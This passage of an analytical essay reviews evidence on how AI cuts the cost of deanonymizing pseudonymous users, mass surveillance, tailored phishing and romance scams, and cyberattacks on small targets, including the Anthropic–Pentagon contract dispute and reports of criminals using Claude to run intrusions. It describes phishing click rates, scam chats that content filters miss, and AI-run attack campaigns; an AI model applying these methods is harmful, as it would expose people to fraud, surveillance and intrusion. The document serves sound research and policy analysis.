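There is better evidence on whether a model can recognise a person from what they write. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested models on accounts whose owners the researchers could verify. Some accounts came from the technology forum Hacker News and belonged to users who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers before testing. In other tests, they split a Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts and checked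 whether a model could match them. They also tried a set of redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published.

| Test | People to identify | Correctly identified | Share of the matches offered that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, from the open web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| LinkedIn members, among 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users, from one group of film forums to another | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |
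| Reddit users, before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | about a third | 99% |
| Scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | 27% | 82% |

In the first test the model named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. An older automated method, which researchers had used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found only 0.1% of the people in the second test at the same level of accuracy. The film forums were much harder because nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. People who post a lot are much easier to identify. At a looser standard of 90% accuracy, the model matched 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

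Lermen and colleagues' conclusion that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous accounts "no longer holds" is too strong for the average account. As they acknowledge, somebody who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile was probably not trying to hide. Every account in the table's two largest tests also had a true match in the pool, whereas a real investigator would not know whether the person was there. The researchers also had to judge by hand whether each answer about the scientists was right. But the models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

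The cost is at least as important as the accuracy. Each attempt in the first test cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator might need hours. Lermen and colleagues think the models pick up the same clues that a skilled investigator would, and Nico Dekens of the intelligence software company ShadowDragon said much the same in MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026). Models therefore supply mainly labour, but also some skill. According to the article, most people would fail at some of the tasks, such as working out a writer's native language, without expert training.

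### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the use of AI on data about Americans became part of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US military. The military had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic's terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

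On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government keep a supplier out of defence contracts. He made the designation formal on March 3.

Anthropic defended its surveillance clause on the grounds that the government can buy data about Americans without a warrant. Amodei argued that each record may be harmless by itself, but that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

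The government answered that the clause was unnecessary and that a supplier should not impose it. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that law and department policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in such surveillance, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

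The Pentagon also argued that it could not depend on Claude in an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. It made Michael worry that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

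The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as mass domestic surveillance. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not include its purchases of commercial data. An official could therefore sincerely say that the department does not conduct such surveillance even while it analyses bought records of millions of Americans, which is close to what Amodei feared.

Courts have so far decided other questions. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under a different statute. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, according to a Reuters report in the New York Post, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation 2–1. The majority held that the law covers the risk that a supplier will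 manipulate a product to make it fail, whatever the supplier's motive. It considered Anthropic's lack of a kill switch irrelevant because the company shapes each new version through training and the military cannot rely forever on an old one. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, which Bot Mutiny also covered, it argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still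 pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would still have access to capable models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says that its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but the scope of that ban also depends on what counts as mass domestic surveillance.

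### Other limits on mass spying

A shortage of analysts is only one possible reason American agencies have not spied on everyone. It was probably not the main reason for phone records and locations, because computers could already search those. The NSA had sophisticated tools for analysing intercepted communications by 2013, and the FBI has run millions of searches for information about Americans in databases that include Section 702 material. The shortage mattered more for conversations and posts, because their meaning depends on context and a keyword search finds too much or too little.

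The law has sometimes been the stronger limit. The NSA was able to search the phone records it collected in bulk from Americans, but after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme, Congress restricted it and later ended it. Agencies can also violate legal limits that are still in force. The court that oversees Section 702 found that the FBI's violations of the section's search rules were "persistent and widespread". They included searches for people arrested during protests.

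Bad data and false matches might also make mass spying useless. In the first test by Lermen and colleagues, the model named the wrong person in about 7% of cases. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts even if the rate of correct ones falls. Suppose an agency ran the same system on a million accounts whose owners were more careful, and the model correctly identified only 10% of them. The agency would get 100,000 correct names and about 74,000 wrong ones, and couldn't tell them apart. It could make far fewer mistakes by setting a higher confidence threshold, but it would also identify fewer people. Otherwise, it would again need scarce investigators to check the names.

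An agency that does not mind mistakes can skip the checking. Just Security points out that an analyst may have more to fear from ignoring a warning that proves right than from acting on one that proves wrong. The person who ends up on a watchlist then bears the consequences of a false match. Predictions are even harder to check, because if a model flags somebody as a future attacker and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something changed the person's mind. Errors therefore protect people more from an agency that has to prove its case in court than from one that only has to decide whom to question at the border.

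Officials may also not want to spy on everyone, as Parnell said of the Pentagon. The Army's files show that such restraint can fail, and Just Security argues that the Trump administration has openly said it intends to use the government's powers against its opponents. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires national security uses of AI to respect Americans' civil liberties and privacy, but it does not explain how agencies should do so.

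An agency that needs more analysts also needs more officials who are willing to take part. The Army's programme relied on the cooperation of 1,500 agents, any of whom could have refused or told a reporter. Snowden showed how much one insider can disclose. If models do most of the reading, an agency will need the cooperation of fewer people, and fewer will know enough to object.

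## Scams written for a single victim

A fraudster who emails strangers can reach far more people than he has time to deal with. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but everyone who answers expects a reply, and the conversation may go on for weeks before any money arrives. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses these demands on the fraudster's time to explain why so many scam emails tell a story that hardly anyone believes.

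The letters describe a huge fortune, usually gained through corruption. In one website's collection, 51% of the letters mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. By 2011 this kind of fraud was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". The fraudsters were already lying about their names and their money, so they could easily have claimed to live in a country less associated with fraud, such as Switzerland.

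### Why an absurd letter could pay

Herley's explanation is that an absurd letter saves labour. Suppose a fraudster answers everybody who writes back. Some of them will eventually send money, and Herley calls these people viable. The rest are false positives, who take up hours of the fraudster's time and then grow suspicious, ask a relative for advice or refuse at the last step. Answering everyone makes a profit only if

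**share who are viable × gain from each > share who are not × cost of each failed conversation**

If only one in 100 people a fraudster corresponds with will eventually pay, he profits only if the gain from that person is more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation. He cannot see how credulous a stranger is, but if he sends a ridiculous letter, most of the people who would later have backed out never reply. The letter also puts off some people who would have paid.

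These invented numbers compare two letters that a fraudster might send to the same list of people. Each victim sends $2,000.

| | Plausible letter | Absurd letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who eventually pay | 60 | 30 |
| False positives | 9,940 | 470 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 | −$80,000 | +$50,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $0.20 | +$118,000 | +$59,900 |

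At $20 a conversation, the plausible letter brings in twice as many victims as the absurd one but loses money, because the fraudster spends almost $200,000 on people who never pay. At 20 cents, it earns about twice as much as the absurd letter. The plausible letter becomes profitable below $12 a conversation and earns more than the absurd one below about $6.30.

In Herley's model, most of the people a fraudster could rob escape. In one of his examples, 2,000 people in a population of 200 million can be robbed, and each would repay the cost of an attack 100 times over. The attacker is fairly good at picking them out. Given one person he could rob and one he could not, he ranks them correctly 90% of the time. His most profitable strategy still reaches only 80 of the 2,000, because pursuing the rest would waste too much effort on people who would never pay. He could do better with more practice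 at recognising victims, but he needs many victims to practise on.

Herley had no data on which letters succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that beginners may copy an old, low-effort format and mostly fail, while a few better letters bring in the money. That would undermine Herley's explanation of the Nigerian letters, but fraudsters would still have to decide whom to spend time on.

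There is better evidence that they do make such decisions. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in South-East Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. The compounds specialise in "romance-baiting", in which a worker befriends or courts a stranger over weeks of messages before a senior colleague steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In the first few conversations, workers find out the person's job, city, family background and investing experience. They then drop anyone who has little money, seldom replies or keeps expressing doubts.

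### What changes when conversation is cheap

Herley's model covers the case in which an attack costs nothing, with spam as an approximate example. The attacker then has no reason to leave anybody out, provided that somebody eventually pays. If an AI model could conduct the whole conversation for pennies, the same would be true of frauds that used to take weeks of work. The extra 30 victims in the table are people who would have ignored the absurd letter. Mild scepticism used to protect them because, even if a patient fraudster could eventually have talked them round, doing so wasn't worth the time.

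Cheap conversation also helps fraudsters who have little money. Herley imagines a beginner with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds, on average, once in 1,000 attempts. The beginner has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget would pay for 50,000 attempts and yield about 50 victims.

Some specialists who work against scams expect newcomers of this kind. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops with 43 experts on online harm, held between March 2024 and January 2025, including one on scams. One participant in the scam workshop predicted that people who had never committed fraud would start because it had become so easy. Another said this was already happening more often, since scamming now took less skill and money. The workshops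 also covered how one person could oversee dashboards of chatbots instead of messaging a few people himself. The study records informed opinion and does not measure the number of new fraudsters. Each workshop had only eight to ten participants and took place at a Google office, and most of the researchers work for Google.

AI would also weaken scam-baiting, a defence Herley favoured, in which volunteers pose as promising victims to waste fraudsters' time. Herley calculated that these decoys could be powerful, because in some conditions a tenfold drop in the share of viable targets cuts the number of victims more than a thousandfold. But a volunteer who keeps a fraudster's chatbot talking for a week may cost the fraudster only a few cents.

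### Emails tailored to one person

Most experiments on AI-written fraud measure how many people click a link in an email. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment with 112 people, 30–44% of recipients clicked links in emails written by an early GPT model. The click rate was 19–28% for generic phishing emails and 69–79% for emails that people designed by hand using an expert set of rules about persuasion.

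Within about a year, models seemed to have caught up with human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails, 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had helped to improve. The software also found accurate and useful information for 88% of its targets. The researchers first posted these results in December 2024, as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, so the models tested are now about two years old.

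With about 25 people in each group, the experiment was too small to prove that the model equalled the experts, because a few more or fewer clicks would have made their results differ. The difference between 12% and 54% is much harder to attribute to chance.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. This far larger experiment found a smaller effect, and humans clearly outperformed the language models.

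| Type of email | Emails delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 4% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 4% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10% |
| Personalised by people | 99 | 24% |

The table probably overstates what personalisation by AI achieved. The personalised emails went only to people about whom a web search had found something. Most recipients of generic emails seem to have had no such information online, and people without it clicked less. Among people with a small or moderate amount of public information, 12–13% clicked on a personalised AI email and 7–8% on a generic AI one. Personalisation therefore raised the click rate in those groups by about two-thirds, whereas the table suggests that it more than doubled the rate. The groups appear to have been small, so the figure is uncertain.

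People with the most public information were the least likely to click, at about 6%. When the model had many facts about someone, it tended to paraphrase them until little personal detail remained, but when it had only a few, it used them almost word for word. A large public profile may therefore not make someone an easy target, at least for models of this quality.

The experiment may have understated how well the emails would work in a real attack, because the university had warned its staff about phishing a week earlier and the researchers used small models that anyone can download and run. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of them work, argues that click rates would probably be higher elsewhere. The researchers had also exempted their own server from the university's spam filter, but this probably did little to raise click rates. When they ran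 the emails through the filter, it flagged only one of 3,949.

The costs differed more than the click rates. People needed almost 12 hours to write 100 personalised emails, or about seven minutes each. The automated system took 45 seconds per email and cost about three cents. If the human writers earned $30 an hour, each email would cost $3.60 and each click about $15, compared with 30 cents per click for the automated system. The emails people wrote were still more dangerous, but automation made it affordable to tailor emails to people on whom criminals would not previously have spent seven minutes.

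Personal details may work by making readers less wary. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers judged 35 AI-written emails, and the more personalised an email seemed, the less suspicious they tended to find it. On average, they also rated the emails as more realistic than another group rated a set of existing phishing emails. But these readers knew they were assessing emails, and someone with a full inbox may behave differently.

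Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* tested phishing emails on older people, who have more to lose. Journalists and the phishing researcher Fred Heiding sent nine emails written by five chatbots to 108 older American volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked, and five of the nine emails drew clicks. The emails, on topics such as charities and discounts for pensioners, were not tailored to individuals, which may be one reason the rate was so far below the 54% in Heiding's earlier experiment.

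The test had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the chatbots wrote better emails than a human fraudster would have. According to Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the Reuters report, the journalists chose the nine most convincing emails out of several dozen, as a criminal might. The report compares the result with the 5.8% success rate of simulated phishing emails that clients of Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, sent to their own employees. Employees and pensioners differ too much for this comparison to be more than weak evidence about AI.

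### A week of conversation

Romance-baiting requires building trust over weeks, whereas getting someone to click a link takes only a moment of inattention. To test whether an AI model could build such trust, Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that they would spend a week getting to know two people over WhatsApp. One of the two was actually an AI model. The volunteers texted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and on the seventh day each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

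Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) installed the app that the model recommended and about four (18%) installed the one that the human recommended. Participants also reported trusting the model significantly more than the human and sent it 70–80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener". Some briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, often because their partner seemed to know so much.

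The result shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendship for a week, but it is weaker evidence that models would make better fraudsters. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their jobs. Workers in the compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the model recommended a productivity app, and some volunteers may have preferred one to the other. Installing a free app at a friend's suggestion is also very different from sending that friend one's savings.

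The same researchers ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them. Each message is harmless by itself, since friends also ask about each other's day. A filter that looks for threats or explicit requests for money has nothing to find until late in the fraud.

Some compounds already use AI for part of this work. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about it from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers routinely used it to translate, polish their writing and draft replies. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described more ambitious trials, such as having one worker answer several victims at once with a model's help, and none reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people.

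The main obstacle they named was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for enough use of a model. The syndicates had overcome the labour shortage in Herley's model by trafficking people, so they had less to gain from automation than a lone fraudster. That may not last, because models keep getting cheaper to run and a crackdown on the compounds would make forced labour harder to use. For these reasons, Gressel and colleagues forecast full automation of the early conversation.

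### Language as a separate barrier

Herley notes that English is not the native language of most Nigerians, so Nigerian fraudsters had to master it to write to Americans. The effort was worthwhile because English reaches hundreds of millions of people, whereas Icelandic reaches fewer than 400,000. A gang that hires or trains Icelandic speakers has to recover the expense from that small population, which gives Icelanders some protection. A model can translate a message into a language with few speakers for little more than it costs to translate it into Spanish. If the translation is good enough, this largely removes the protection.

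Criminals use models as translators. The insiders in the compounds told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT let workers write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian like native speakers. Three former forced labourers gave Reuters similar accounts. One of them, Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent about four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border, called ChatGPT the AI tool that scammers used most.

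But each of those six languages has tens of millions of speakers, and a syndicate that traffics people from many countries could have found workers who spoke them. The interviews are good evidence that models have replaced interpreters, but they do not establish that fraud has spread to countries fraudsters used to ignore.

Finland, Hungary, Iceland and Japan would be better places to look for that, since relatively few foreigners write their languages well. A rise in total fraud there would not be enough evidence, because new payment methods or better reporting could also cause it. The most useful evidence would be police or regulators' records that separate scams in the national language from scams in English and show whether the first kind grew faster after good translation became cheap. Figures from email filter vendors would need more caution, because vendors see only their customers'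 mail and benefit when customers are alarmed.

Finnish and Japanese have far more digital text than Mongolian or Uyghur, so models should handle them better. Any protection left in Finland or Japan is therefore more likely to come from foreign scammers' lack of local knowledge, such as how a Finnish bank addresses its customers. A gang that can produce perfect Finnish may still get that wrong, but it can learn the bank's style from a few genuine letters.

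### The official losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes the main American count of reported online fraud. In 2025 it received more than a million complaints and its annual report included a section on AI, both for the first time. The categories in the table overlap.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
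| Fraud carried out online | about 453,000 | more than $17.7 billion |
| Cryptocurrency fraud | 181,565 | more than $11 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million |

Complaints that mention AI thus made up about 2% of the total and 4% of the losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as "a floor, not a ceiling". Most of that sum, more than $632 million, came from investment scams (Chowdhury, *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*, 2026).

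PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI, so the figure does not measure how much fraud AI caused. A victim is likely to mention AI after seeing a fake video of a celebrity, but cannot know whether a model translated the messages of an apparent friend. If the insiders' accounts are typical, AI played some part in most recent romance-baiting, and hardly any of those victims would have known. The count may also be too high in places, since some complaints about investment scams probably mention AI only because the scammers promised large profits from an AI trading program. Some of the frauds that AI did contribute to may have succeeded without it.

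Reported losses are growing. Complaints rose 17% from 2024 to 2025, and reported losses among people over 60 rose 37% to about $7.7 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of cryptocurrency, larger criminal organisations or a greater willingness to complain.

Many victims never report being scammed. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, gives a different total for reported scams, a record $15.9 billion, and compares it with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. One victim it describes lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. The estimates are about 30 times the reported total, so a modest change in how many victims come forward could hide a real change in the amount of fraud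 or be mistaken for one.

### Moving the money

A fraudster gains nothing from a persuasive message unless the money reaches him and stays there. Herley, citing his work with Dinei Florêncio, pointed out that criminals can steal passwords by the million but must recruit and manage "mules", who receive stolen money and pass it on, to empty the bank accounts. Herley considers a thief to have failed if he has a customer's password but cannot make an irreversible transfer. If mules are scarcer than passwords, better phishing emails will produce many more stolen passwords but not much more stolen money.

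Checks on payments can still protect people who have already fallen for a scam, however well it was written. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on one of the emails in the Reuters test, had given his card details to a real fraudster the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

The objection is much weaker when victims send the money themselves. Victims of romance-baiting believe they are investing, so they willingly buy and transfer cryptocurrency, and no bank can simply reverse the payment. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports that cryptocurrency payments account for about half of the losses in the FBI's count. Criminals still have to launder the proceeds, but that has not kept the business small. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75 billion passed through scam-linked cryptocurrency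 accounts in four years.

Skilled staff may be the tighter limit. In a compound division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues studied, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust. The other 13%, or about 39 people, persuaded victims to invest, laundered the money, ran the technology and managed everyone else. All the insiders said that senior specialists handled the final stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. If models took over all the earlier conversation, those 39 people still could not rob ten times as many victims. Even if all 300 workers were specialists, the division could handle only about eight times as many, and people with those skills are presumably hard to find.

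The syndicate could instead keep the 39 specialists and make the same money without the other 261 workers. That would remove one reason to traffic people into compounds, but it would also make the fraud harder to stop. Police can raid a building that holds hundreds of captives, some of whom escape and describe what they saw. A few dozen specialists with rented computers could work from anywhere, and none of them would be working against their will.

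## Cyberattacks on targets that were not worth an expert's time

Breaking into computers used to take training, unlike fraud, which anyone who can write a letter can attempt. This protected small organisations, because the experts who could have broken in were busy with more valuable targets, and most of the criminals willing to rob a small firm lacked the skill.

Small targets have been protected by experts' lack of time and amateurs' lack of skill, and AI could remove either protection without the other. If models only made experts faster, a dentist's office would face more expert intruders but no more amateurs. Experts would still ignore the office if models only made amateurs capable, but thousands of newcomers would try to break in. Experiments on cost help show whether small targets are now worth an expert's time, while reports of misuse and tests of capability are better evidence of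 what unskilled people can do.

### Searching half a million emails

An intruder who gets into a firm's mailboxes still has to find something in them worth money. Carlini and colleagues tested how well AI models do this on half a million emails sent or received by 150 Enron employees. They compared the models with software that companies use to find secrets in their own files before anyone leaks them.

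| Search for passwords in the Enron emails | Older software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | just over 300 | over 600 |
| Share of results that were really passwords | just under 70% | over 95% |
| Cost of searching all the emails | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |

The language model found about twice as many passwords with far fewer false alarms, but it cost at least 40 times as much. The researchers estimated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a stolen password would bring in more than 40 cents. The saving over human labour is much larger, since a person who spent ten seconds on each email would need almost 1,400 hours to read them all.

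The older software also worked poorly outside English. The researchers translated 1,000 of the documents, half of which contained passwords, into ten languages. The software found about 330 passwords in English but only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The language model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages.

In a more ambitious test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that employee wrote to. It found that one trader was married and having an affair with a colleague, which it could infer only by reading many messages together. No other model they tried could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. The researchers report only one such affair, so a blackmailer would have had to extort several thousand dollars from one man to break even.

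The emails are more than 20 years old, and people share passwords by email less often now. The experiment also started with the emails already in hand, while a real attacker would need the skill to break in and get them. It therefore shows only that a model can replace the labour that follows a break-in.

### Software that nobody had checked

The same researchers also looked for flaws in software that experts had no reason to study. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 flaws. The researchers checked them by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 for each serious flaw.

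An attacker who could reach all 1,000 users of an extension would need to make only nine cents from each to recover $90. The true cost was higher because people had to check the reports, and the model could not build a working attack. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were still too expensive in 2025 but expected prices to fall.

Honest experts had neglected these extensions too. Large software companies pay researchers who report flaws, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, while the maker of a small program may not have a contact address for security problems. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in these extensions, only one developer replied. The shortage of experts thus kept attackers away from obscure software, along with the people who might have made it safer.

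### Cheaper and stronger models

By 2025 a small model, GPT-4o mini, could find the Enron passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had at its launch, for less than a hundredth of the price. The cost of the blackmail search has probably fallen too. The slowest price fall that Carlini and colleagues cite is ninefold, which would bring a $3,000 search down to about $330 now, or a little over $2 per employee. The most capable model at any given time may still be expensive, though.

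The models' ability has improved even more. In April 2026 Anthropic tested whether its models could turn already fixed flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

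Nicholas Carlini said that, using Mythos, he had found more flaws in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life combined. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These results come from Mythos's developer, Anthropic, but people outside the company noticed a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written reports of flaws had been mostly worthless until early 2026, when they suddenly became good.

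The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux fixed the flaws that Anthropic reported. Widely used software may therefore become safer as models improve, at least for people who install the fixes. Obscure software may not benefit in the same way, because a model can find its flaws just as easily but there may be nobody to fix them.

### Organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install updates late. They expect AI to make attacks cheap enough to be worth launching against more of these firms. They also expect it to let attackers exploit newly discovered flaws sooner, so a firm that catches up with today's best practice may again be too slow.

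Murphy and Stone use a 2019 model by the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe to answer the common claim that AI will help defenders as much as attackers. The model assumes that any system contains a limited number of flaws. If both sides spend little on finding them, an attacker who looks slightly harder will probably find one that the defender has missed, but if both spend a lot, the defender can find nearly all of them first. Better tools should therefore help Google, which already searches its software intensively, but may harm a firm that does not search at all.

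The model is a simplification, since every software update can add new flaws, but this does not affect Murphy and Stone's main point that a defender gains nothing from a tool it never uses. Firms also have less reason to use such tools than would be best for society, because much of the harm from leaked personal data falls on their customers.

A criminal operation that came to light in June 2026 shows how exposed website owners already are if they patch late. The group had left one of its servers open to the public. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it targeted more than 1.4 million websites, though it broke into far fewer. According to eSecurity Planet's *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed*, the group resold access to the sites it took over, and its tools targeted 27 flaws that were all already known.

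Most of the group's successes came from a single website add-on. Bassill's *Three weeks with the door open* reports that the group tried 45,057 sites that used the add-on and took control of 17,064 of them, or 38%. The add-on's developers had released a fix months earlier. Against another add-on, the group succeeded on only 7% of the sites it tried.

Attackers can run publicly available attack code against long lists of sites without AI, so a shortage of experts never protected small websites from crude bulk attacks. The shortage did limit what attackers could do with those sites afterwards, because whoever bought access to 17,000 of them would have to spend time on each one to make much money.

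Criminals who use AI still ration experts' time. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help run attacks. The operation scanned millions of targets and broke into more than 900, and the operator then chose which victims to pursue. Many of the others may have escaped serious harm because they were not worth the trouble. Cheap automated searches like the one Carlini and colleagues ran on the Enron emails could make the less promising victims worth pursuing too.

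A small organisation can also lose its data without anyone choosing it as a target. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a criminal who broke into a company that supplied software over the internet and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a related case, an attacker took data from thousands of a supplier's customers. The suppliers were valuable enough to attract attackers, so obscurity did little to protect their small customers.

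Everything connected to the internet is a potential target, as Anthropic concludes, but its claim that obscurity no longer protects anyone goes further than the evidence on who will be attacked. The operator in the DFIR case still had to choose among 900 victims.

### Ability without skill

Bruce Schneier's essay on the gap between skill and ability, from Schneier on Security, deals mainly with amateurs. He argues that most current AI models, not just the best ones, can carry out cyberattacks with little direction. They do better with a skilled person in charge, but they depend on one less and less. He also thinks developers cannot remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it.

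One anonymous reader replied that the number of unskilled attackers hardly matters, because a defence that stops one of them will stop them all. This is largely true for an organisation with good defences, which is why a bank can ignore thousands of clumsy attempts a day. But it does not help a firm whose defences would fail the first time anyone tested them. And a defence that stops amateurs today may not stop them later if each new model makes them more capable.

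*AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, in Communications of the ACM, collects the views of several security specialists. One expects AI to help novices more than experienced criminals, because novices start with nothing. Others point to what novices would still lack, such as money for computing power and an understanding of how people inside a particular company behave. Industrial equipment is especially hard to attack without detailed knowledge of the site. These are informed opinions, mostly from people who work for security companies, and the limits they describe may not last as models improve.

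### What AI companies have seen

Companies that run AI models can observe some of their criminal customers. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker appeared to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm the activity caused or could have caused. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

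Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of this rise may come from Anthropic getting better at detecting serious attackers. They also included only accounts they had enough detail about, so the sample may not represent all misuse. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

Guru and colleagues' finding about skill is more directly relevant to Schneier's argument. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. A typical account used AI for 16 different attack methods, which the researchers say might have suggested a well-funded and experienced group five years earlier.

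Most attackers used Claude to prepare for an intrusion, not to carry out the hardest parts. About two-thirds had it help write malicious software, while only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Models may not have been much help with this step, or the attackers may never have got that far or may have preferred other tools. The 54 had higher risk scores than average. In the second half of the year, more attackers with low or moderate skill used Claude during live intrusions.

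The most serious case in the sample was a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a group it suspected of working for a state. The group had built a system in which Claude carried out most stages of an attack by itself, and it broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. This group was skilled, but Anthropic's September 2026 report says that every kind of attacker it investigated, including people acting alone, had since adopted the same method, and that anyone can download software that does much of the same job.

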